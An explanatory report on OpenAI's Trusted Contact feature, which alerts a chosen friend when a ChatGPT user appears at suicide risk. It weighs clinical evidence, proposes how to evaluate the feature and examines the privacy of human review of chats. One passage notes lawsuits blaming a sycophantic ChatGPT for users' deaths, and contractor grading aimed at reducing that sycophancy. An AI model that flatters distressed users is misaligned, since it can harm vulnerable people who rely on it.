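Safety planning, which the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed, is the best studied of these. A clinician and a patient write a short list, in the patient's own words, of warning signs of a crisis, ways of coping, people to contact, professional and emergency services, and steps to make the patient's surroundings safer. Naming a trusted contact resembles one item on this list, the people to contact.

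In 2018 Stanley and colleagues published a study of 1,640 patients at nine emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for military veterans. All had come in because of a suicide-related concern but did not need to be admitted. At five departments, 1,186 patients made a safety plan, and staff then phoned them at least twice to check on their risk, revise the plan and encourage them to attend treatment. At the other four, 454 patients received the usual care.

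Over the next six months, 36 patients who had the plan and the calls (3.0%) and 24 in the other group (5.3%) engaged in suicidal behaviour, according to their medical records. The difference is about one patient in every 44. Patients who had the plan and the calls also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

Patients in this study received whatever their hospital offered, so differences between the hospitals may explain some of the result. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, a 2025 review, wrongly describes the study as a randomised trial. About 88% of the patients were men and their average age was in the late forties, so the result may not apply equally to ChatGPT's users.

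Other studies support this. The review cites a combined estimate that safety planning lowers the risk of suicidal behaviour in adults by 43%, with a plausible range from 20% to 59%. It also cites a trial across eight emergency departments in which wider screening and safety planning reduced later suicides and suicide-related health care visits by 43%. The evidence for young people is more limited. In one trial of a crisis programme that involved families, 92% of young patients received follow-up care, compared with 76% under usual care.

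One programme for suicidal patients included calls to relatives. Brown University (2017) reports on a trial of it with nearly 1,400 patients at eight hospitals. The programme combined extra screening, guidance on safety planning and regular phone calls. Patients who received it had a 20% lower risk of a new attempt than those under standard care, and made 30% fewer attempts in total. According to *ReachCare Mobile Apps for Patients Experiencing Suicidality in the Emergency Department*, the callers offered supportive counselling to both the patient and a family member for 12 months. The researchers tested all the parts together, so it is unclear how much the calls to relatives contributed.

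A plan seems to work better with further support than on its own. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review published in July 2026, found this to be one of the most consistent results across studies. Programmes that added follow-up calls, referrals or coordinated care generally did better. An alert without such follow-up is more like a plan on its own.

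### Evidence from nominated supporters

The Youth-Nominated Support Team is closer to Trusted Contact because it relies on people the patient chooses. In this American programme, teenagers in hospital for suicide risk name several people to support them after they go home. Staff explain the teenager's difficulties and treatment to these supporters, who then stay in regular contact with the teenager.

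The psychologist Cheryl King and her colleagues first tested the Youth-Nominated Support Team programme with 289 teenagers, randomly assigning them to the programme plus usual treatment or to usual treatment alone. *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)* reports no overall effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts after six months, although girls who had actually taken part reported a larger fall in suicidal thoughts.

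For the second version, the researchers allowed only adults as supporters and shortened the programme from six months to three. They randomly assigned 223 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to the programme and 225 to usual treatment. Teenagers in the programme had between three and four supporters on average. The results, published in 2009, were again disappointing. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews such programmes, the two groups did not differ significantly in suicidal thoughts, depression, negative attitudes about the future or everyday functioning.

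*Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents* (King, Arango and colleagues, 2019) reports a later follow-up of the same trial, which checked all 448 participants against national death records. Over 11 to 14 years, two people from the programme group had died (0.9%), compared with 13 from the usual-treatment group (5.8%). MDedge, a medical news service, gives the hazard ratio as 6.62, meaning the death rate was more than six times as high under usual treatment.

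This is the strongest evidence that involving chosen adults might save lives, but it rests on 15 deaths from any cause, not only suicide. If each death had been equally likely to occur in either group, a split this uneven would happen by chance in about one in 135 trials. However, the researchers measured several outcomes and had not chosen mortality as a main one in advance. With ten independent outcomes, the probability of at least one result this unlikely arising by chance is about 7%.

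It is also hard to explain why a three-month programme that made no measurable difference to suicidal thoughts would reduce deaths over the following decade. The supporters might have stayed in the teenagers' lives and helped in ways that the early questionnaires missed. King and colleagues called for another trial that would also examine how the programme works. SPRC's *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality*, from an American centre for suicide prevention, says it is very difficult to draw conclusions from so few deaths.

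Research on other treatments doesn't resolve the question. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm*, a 2025 analysis of 24 trials with 3,470 teenagers, found no significant effect on mortality. Six of those who received therapy died, compared with 15 of those who didn't. With so few deaths, the analysis could easily have missed a benefit.

### How an alert differs from these programmes

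The table compares the main features of the two programmes with Trusted Contact.

| | Safety planning (2018 study) | Youth-Nominated Support Team (second version) | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Adults at an emergency department | Teenagers in hospital for suicide risk | Adults who choose to enrol |
| Who identifies the risk | Clinicians who meet the patient | Clinicians who meet the patient | Software, then a reviewer who reads the conversation |
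| People the patient knows | Names on a written plan | Three or four adults in regular contact | One adult whom OpenAI asks to check in |
| Professional support | At least two calls to the patient | Education and weekly calls for the adults | A written guide for the contact |
| Duration | Follow-up calls after the visit | Three months | A single alert for each concern, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |

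According to *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II*, programme staff phoned the nominated adults every week for three months, so they could ask for advice if they were worried. A trusted contact who has a difficult conversation with the user has only OpenAI's guide and whatever local services they can find.

Clinicians also need training to do safety planning well. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, a trial with people leaving jail, each participant had one session, with four follow-up phone calls planned with the same clinician over six months. The researchers trained and supervised the clinicians and rated a sample of the sessions for quality. Ticking a consent box and entering a friend's email address is a much smaller step and is unlikely to achieve as much.

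Trusted Contact has some advantages. An alert can go out even if the user does nothing, while a safety plan helps only if the patient remembers it and acts on it in a crisis. A trusted contact hears about a specific recent concern, possibly one the user has told nobody else about, whereas the nominated adults in King's trials had to notice for themselves that a teenager was getting worse. The feature can also reach people who never go to hospital.

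The alerts probably help some people, mainly those who have a capable contact and would accept a call. The clinical studies make the general idea plausible, but they do not justify applying a figure such as 43% to Trusted Contact, because the patients in those studies received much more than a message to a friend.

### What an evaluation would have to measure

An evaluation would first have to measure how many people have an active contact and what share of users at serious risk have one. OpenAI should be able to count the first and estimate the second. The evaluation would then need to cover how often contacts open the alert, how soon they reach the user and what they do next. OpenAI may be able to see that a contact opened the alert, but it would have to ask them whether they phoned the user.

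The outcomes that matter most are the user's suicidal thoughts, attempts and use of professional care in the following months. The evaluation should also cover harms, such as unwanted visits from emergency services, damaged relationships and users who stop confiding in anyone. MDedge reports that no patient had to leave the Youth-Nominated Support Team because of adverse effects, but professionals helped its supporters.

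Surveys alone would miss people who have died and may miss people who are very unwell. Stanley and colleagues used medical records, and King and colleagues used death records. OpenAI could ask users at enrolment to let independent researchers use both kinds of records.

The evaluation would also need a fair comparison. Comparing how users feel before and after an alert would mislead, because people send their most worrying messages when they feel worst, and many would feel better a week later even if nobody had called. Comparing enrolled users with everyone else would also mislead. Those who enrol have someone they trust, which may protect them even without alerts, but they may also have enrolled because they had been through a crisis.

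A randomised trial would avoid these problems, but OpenAI could hardly withhold alerts at random from people who were counting on them. It could instead prompt a random half of eligible users to enrol, then compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other, whether or not they enrolled. Nobody would lose access, since the others could still find the feature in the settings.

Such a trial would have to be large. In the 2018 study, safety planning and phone calls cut suicidal behaviour from 5.3% to 3.0% over six months. If Trusted Contact worked as well, a direct comparison would need about 1,200 people at risk in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if the prompt persuaded only one person in ten to enrol, the difference between the groups would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to about 0.23, and the trial would need roughly 150,000 people in each group.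 Few researchers could recruit that many, but OpenAI might be able to. NPR estimates from the company's data that more than a million users a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT.

A smaller trial could test whether a call from a counsellor makes the alerts more useful. OpenAI could send every alert as usual and offer a random half of the contacts a call the next day. If more of those contacts than of the others reached the user and helped them find care, OpenAI would have good reason to offer the call to every contact.

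Neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published an evaluation of Trusted Contact, and OpenAI's launch post contains no trial results. The company does regularly publish figures on some of its other safety work, such as the 126,597 child safety reports it made to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

OpenAI could next publish figures on the alerts in the Community Safety Report it has promised for early 2027, which will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the report will deal with violence prevention, other community safety issues and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, but the company has not listed the figures it will contain. OpenAI could include the numbers of enrolled users and alerts without revealing anything about an individual.

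## The privacy objections to staff reading flagged chats

Before an alert goes out, a reviewer has to read a conversation the user may have shown to nobody else. If most flags are false alarms, most of these reviews don't help the user. Users agree to this review when they enrol, but they may not understand exactly what it involves.

### Who has objected to Trusted Contact

Critics of the feature itself include two Indian clinicians. Samir Parikh, who directs mental health at the hospital company Fortis Healthcare, told NDTV that a therapist understands when and how to involve someone else, ideally with the patient's consent. He thinks AI lacks that discretion. Nimesh Desai, a senior psychiatrist, questioned whether algorithms could capture "the finer nuances of various thought anomalies".

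Neither of them objected to staff reading chats. If anything, their arguments favour it, because a reviewer adds some of the judgement they find missing in software. The privacy objection comes from NDTV itself, which warns that users may stop being honest with ChatGPT if it might alert a parent or spouse. NDTV also asks whether reviewers, whom it assumes to be in Silicon Valley, would understand Indian culture.

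Web Sage Education's unsigned editorial *When the Chat Window Watches Back* makes the most direct attack on staff access. It complains that software scans everything the user types, employees read what the software flags, and someone the user "did not invite into the conversation" finds out. The editorial recommends the publisher's own AI tool for schools as a better approach and discloses this conflict of interest.

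The editorial distinguishes surveillance from "visibility", where the person knows who can see what and has agreed to it. Trusted Contact does fairly well by that test, since users enrol, choose the contact and receive a notice. However, the editorial is right about the scanning, because OpenAI runs classifiers across its services and declining to enrol doesn't stop software from checking a user's messages.

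Euro Weekly News' *ChatGPT can now warn a friend or family member* (2026) raises the question of how involved AI companies should be when adults seem distressed, without taking a side.

Much of the anger about OpenAI's monitoring concerns police referrals, which are separate from the messages Trusted Contact sends to a friend. The objections to referrals are serious. Futurism asked how OpenAI would work out a user's location, and whether a prankster could impersonate someone to send armed police to their home. Many of its readers feared that officers would make a mental health crisis worse. Michelle Martin, a labour researcher at Harvard Law School, mocked the policy as "more surveillance to balance out the death".

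### Three kinds of human reading

People read ChatGPT conversations for at least three purposes, and only one of them is Trusted Contact.

| | Trusted Contact | Rule-breaking | Improving models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose chats | Enrolled users | Any user whose content is flagged | A selection of ChatGPT users |
| Who reads them | A small team of trained reviewers | OpenAI's staff | Hundreds of contractors |
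| Warning before the reading | The notice | None that OpenAI describes | None for the individual chat |
| Possible result for the user | An alert to the contact | A warning, a ban or, for threats to others, a police referral | None directly |

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a study of AI companies' policies on referring users to the authorities, applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The theory holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. A patient expects a doctor to consult a colleague, for example, but not to tell the patient's employer. By the same reasoning, an enrolled user can expect a reviewer to read a message about suicide, but would probably not expect a contractor to read it to grade ChatGPT's reply.

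That grading is codenamed Project Lily. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic and stop it presenting itself as human.

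The contractors don't see usernames, but according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they can see a summary of the user's saved memories, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before contractors see the chats, but concedes that sensitive details can get through. The model it uses for this, Privacy Filter, can miss uncommon identifiers, according to OpenAI's page about it. Even a filter that caught every name and address would struggle to hide the identity of a user who mentions being the only vet on a small island.

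404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before the article appeared, but later pointed to a help page. Someone who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) compares five chatbot services and finds a similar gap between an interface that "invites intimacy" and fine print that most users will never read. OpenAI's competitors also use human readers. Anthropic does so for users who have switched on a setting, and Google's Gemini displays a line telling users about the practice.

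Project Lily could make ChatGPT safer for future users. The families suing OpenAI blame a sycophantic model for several deaths, and reading real conversations is an obvious way to find and correct sycophancy. But a contractor who reads a chat from someone in danger cannot alert that person's friends, because the contractor doesn't know who the person is.

### Users who have not enrolled

OpenAI's staff can apparently read some chats about self-harm from users who have not enrolled in Trusted Contact. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that automated systems may pass "the most critical risks" to people for review. He listed threats to someone's life separately from plans to harm others, so threats to life seem to include users' threats to their own lives. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had described human review only for planned harm to others.

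Such a chat could also reach a human reader in two other ways. OpenAI lets its team review flagged content that may break its rules, and a message that combined suicidal thoughts with a threat against a former partner would probably qualify. A conversation about suicide could also reach Project Lily's contractors. Users can keep new chats out of model training by changing a default setting, which should also keep those chats from the contractors.

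OpenAI has not described any routine in which staff check unenrolled users' chats for suicide risk. Still, someone who avoids Trusted Contact for privacy avoids only one kind of reading by staff, and would not be notified if another kind took place.

### Strangers and intimate disclosures

Many people confide in a chatbot because no person is listening. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, more than half of the participants had turned to AI partly because they feared being judged or misunderstood. For them, human review removes much of what made the conversation possible, even if the reviewer is kind and takes no further action. The reviewer may also read unrelated private details, such as an affair or debts, before reaching the sentence that caused the flag.

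Many people could be affected. In the earlier worked example, nearly four in five flags were false alarms, and about 23% of enrolled users would have at least one false alarm within a year if the errors fell at random. Each false alarm could lead a stranger to read a private conversation for no benefit.

The best reply to these objections is that human review prevents a worse intrusion. Without it, the software's false alarms would go straight to the user's sister or best friend. Many people would rather have a trained stranger read a short story they had written about suicide than have their sister believe it was true.

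OpenAI could also hide the user's name from the reviewer, who doesn't need it to judge a conversation. Software could match the reviewer's decision to the right account afterwards. OpenAI already hides usernames from the contractors on Project Lily, but it has not said whether it does the same for Trusted Contact reviewers. It has also not said whether those reviewers have the duty of confidentiality that it describes for staff who assess threats of violence.

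### What the notice leaves out

ChatGPT notifies the user before the review, but OpenAI's help page describes this as letting them know "that we may notify your trusted contact". A user who reads only that could assume software will make the decision, and may never realise that someone at OpenAI is about to read the conversation.

OpenAI can reply that it discloses the review elsewhere. The launch post and the main help page both mention trained reviewers, and users must go through an information page and a consent toggle to enrol. But someone who enrolled in May may not remember the details during a crisis in November, and may never have read the help page. Child safety experts interviewed by Cha and colleagues agreed that chatbots should keep stating their limitations during a conversation, and the same reasoning supports reminding users who can read their chats.

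One sentence would be enough notice, such as "A trained person will read this conversation before we decide." It might frighten some users into closing the app, which is a reason to test the wording with people who have been suicidal. That risk isn't a good reason to omit the sentence, because a user who learns later that someone read the chat may feel deceived. Since the notice arrives after the user has written the worrying message, only an explanation at enrolment can help them decide what to share.

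### Whether people will stop confiding

NDTV's worry about self-censorship is plausible, and self-censorship could prevent more correct alerts than reviewers' mistakes do. In the worked example, OpenAI sent 1,215 correct alerts a week, and reviewers wrongly rejected 135. If one in five enrolled users at serious risk stopped telling ChatGPT about that risk, the correct alerts would fall to 972, a loss of 243. Those users would also miss the helpline numbers and supportive replies that ChatGPT gives people who confide in it.

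Some evidence suggests that people will still confide when they know someone may act on what they say. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* studied adults who used a mental health chatbot and had agreed to human follow-up of suicide risk. In a group of 650 people with clinical symptoms, 133 screened positive for risk. Over 30 days, disclosures in conversation and new answers to a depression questionnaire raised the number with at least one risk alert to 172, or 26.5% of the group.

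However, the study had no comparison group without human follow-up, so it can't show how many people held something back. Its participants also used a product built for mental health, where they might expect a clinician to be involved. People who use ChatGPT for recipes and tax forms as well as when they are in distress may react differently.

The opt-in rule is a stronger reply, because people who would stop confiding can leave the feature off. Ursula Whiteside told NPR that support group members wanted to choose a contact in advance. They would probably accept some loss of privacy to do so. The rule doesn't help enrolled users who change their minds for one evening. They can remove the contact, who then gets a message about it, or switch to another chatbot that won't alert anyone.

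### Whether the access will widen

OpenAI has already expanded the parental alerts beyond self-harm. It could do the same with adult alerts, and each new category would give reviewers a reason to read more conversations.

Web Sage Education adds two reasons for distrust. On 6 May 2026, the day before OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, Canada's Privacy Commissioner reported that the company had broken privacy law by collecting personal information, without permission, to train ChatGPT. In December 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see. Both companies used personal information for purposes that people may not have expected, though neither case involved a safety feature.

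A less obvious way to widen the use of these reviews would be to train a classifier on them. A flagged conversation with a reviewer's verdict is an ideal labelled example. Training on it could make later flags more accurate and spare other users false alarms, but it would also use what someone disclosed in a crisis for a purpose other than the one they enrolled for. On its help page, OpenAI promises to use a contact's details only to run the feature and keep it secure, but it makes no such promise there about what reviewers read.

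In OpenAI's favour, its help page still limits adult alerts to suicide. Expanding the alerts would not necessarily be bad, since some users might want their contact to hear about an eating disorder. The objection would be much weaker if OpenAI asked enrolled users to consent again before adding a new reason for review.

### OpenAI's promises about privacy

In September 2025, Altman argued that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. He wrote that OpenAI was developing security features to keep users' data "private, even from OpenAI employees", with exceptions such as threats to life.

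Trusted Contact roughly fits that exception, although the threshold for review is lower than "most critical risks" suggests. Project Lily does not fit it, because grading a chatbot's replies is neither an emergency nor an investigation of misuse. Contractors were doing this grading a year after Altman's post. OpenAI has not given ordinary users the level of privacy Altman described, but it has not broken a promise about how ChatGPT worked at the time, because he was describing features still in development.

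OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. The policy still appears to apply to adults. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* includes the post among the policy documents it analyses, which were retrieved in October 2026, and OpenAI's 2026 account of police referrals deals with risks to others.

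That evidence is not confirmation. The word "currently" implies that the policy could change, and OpenAI has not broken down the more than 200 police referrals it reported for the third quarter of 2026. It has also made an exception for teenagers. Altman wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

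Even for adults, the policy limits only what OpenAI itself does. A trusted contact who can't reach the user may call emergency services, as the alert suggests for immediate danger, and in some places police respond to those calls.

### Could an alert work without staff reading the chat?

OpenAI has designed a system called Private Safety Processing that detects risks without showing staff the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed it on 19 August. The system is for businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other software use the models, and that don't allow OpenAI to keep their data.

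The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. In a version still in development, OpenAI would store the content encrypted, and only the customer would hold the keys. Automated systems examine related interactions together, because some dangers become visible only over time. If they find a problem, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the risk, but not the underlying text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share content, for instance to appeal a decision. The only exception to the ban on staff access is for images that may show child sexual abuse.

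Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that OpenAI's zero-retention system, Private Safety Processing, does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT, including the paid ones. OpenAI planned to start rolling it out in September 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days when they use its most capable models.

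A suicide alert could in principle work in a similar way. Software would examine the user's conversations and produce a signal such as "suicide, high severity", and OpenAI would send the contact the usual message. The contact would notice no difference, because the alert contains no chat content. Examining several conversations together might also catch a risk that builds up over days.

In the worked example, removing the reviewers would spare about 6,300 users a week from having a stranger read their chats, but it would make the alerts much less accurate. Correct alerts would rise from 1,215 to 1,350 a week, while the number that alert contacts by mistake would rise about tenfold, from 499 to 4,992. OpenAI would also have to give up its promise that a trained person reviews every alert.

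Instead of having staff read a flagged chat, OpenAI could ask the user whether the software had misunderstood, but a person who intends to die may say that it had. A second model could replace the reviewer, though it might repeat the first one's mistakes. It would be more practical to let users choose, when they enrol, between a human check and a less reliable alert sent without anyone reading the chat. Either way, OpenAI would still know that a particular account had triggered a suicide signal, which is itself sensitive information.

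### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. To use a contact's name, email address and phone number, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" in providing safety features and protecting people's lives and health. In exceptional cases of serious or imminent danger, it may also rely on "vital interests". It probably cannot rely on the contact's consent at first, because the user supplies these details before the contact has agreed. A contact can object by declining the invitation or leaving the role.

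The legal basis for processing users' data is harder to establish. A record that someone may be suicidal is almost certainly health data, for which the regulation sets stricter rules, and legitimate interests alone are not enough. The exception for vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which is rarely true of someone typing to ChatGPT. Explicit consent is therefore the most natural basis, and the toggle on the enrolment form may provide it. OpenAI's help page states the legal basis for contacts' data but not for users' health data.

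If OpenAI relies on consent, two of the earlier complaints also become legal questions. Consent has to be informed, so users must understand that people may read their chats. It must also be as easy to withdraw as to give, which suggests that a European user who withdraws after the notice should be able to stop a review that hasn't begun. Consent at enrolment would not cover people who never enrolled, so OpenAI would need another justification if its software infers that one of them is suicidal.

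Constantin also argues that removing usernames from chats in Project Lily does not free OpenAI from telling users who will receive them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the recipient can identify them. The same complaint would be weaker against Trusted Contact, because OpenAI's public pages mention the reviewers.

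### Chats as evidence in court

No American law gives chatbot conversations the protection that Altman wants, so courts can order OpenAI to hand them over. OpenAI reports that in the first half of 2026 governments made 146 requests for users' content, 620 for other data, such as account details, and 28 emergency requests. Those are small numbers for a service with more than 900 million users, but they don't include demands from private parties in lawsuits.

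Such demands can cover millions of conversations. Dazed reported that in 2025 the *New York Times* and other news organisations suing OpenAI sought to make it keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including deleted chats. OpenAI had to preserve deleted chats for several months before the court ended that duty. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations without identifying details. The lawsuit was unrelated to suicide prevention, but the logs of people who had confided in ChatGPT were as exposed as anyone else's.

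Trusted Contact creates records that a court could demand, such as the flag and the reviewer's decision. The contact would also know that a flagged conversation exists and roughly when it took place, so if the contact and the user later faced each other in court, a lawyer could ask for it. OpenAI could reduce this risk by deleting review records soon after each review ends, but it has not published how long it keeps them.

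### What Samaritans Radar shows about consent

In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter. People who signed up received an email when someone they followed posted a tweet that seemed to show distress, along with advice on how to respond. The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this, and the app did not tell them. About 3,000 people signed up in the first week, which meant the app was monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts.

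Samaritans argued that the tweets were public. Critics, including many people with mental health problems, replied that being able to read a tweet is different from being alerted when its author is most vulnerable. A stalker or an abusive former partner could sign up as easily as a friend. Samaritans first offered an opt-out, then suspended the app nine days after the launch and closed it permanently in March 2015. Britain's data protection regulator concluded that the app had risked causing distress and had probably not complied with the law.

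Trusted Contact is in some ways more intrusive than Samaritans Radar, because it deals with private conversations instead of public posts and lets staff read them, while Samaritans Radar relied on software alone. The main difference is that the person who may one day be in distress enrols in Trusted Contact and chooses who will be alerted, whereas people signed up to Samaritans Radar to get alerts about others, who had no say. A stalker therefore can't sign up to receive someone's alerts, although a controlling partner may still pressure someone into naming them as the contact.

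The user's consent does not cover the people they mention. Someone who tells ChatGPT why they want to die may describe a husband's drinking, a daughter's illness or a colleague's affair. A reviewer will read about these people, who did not enroll and will not be notified.
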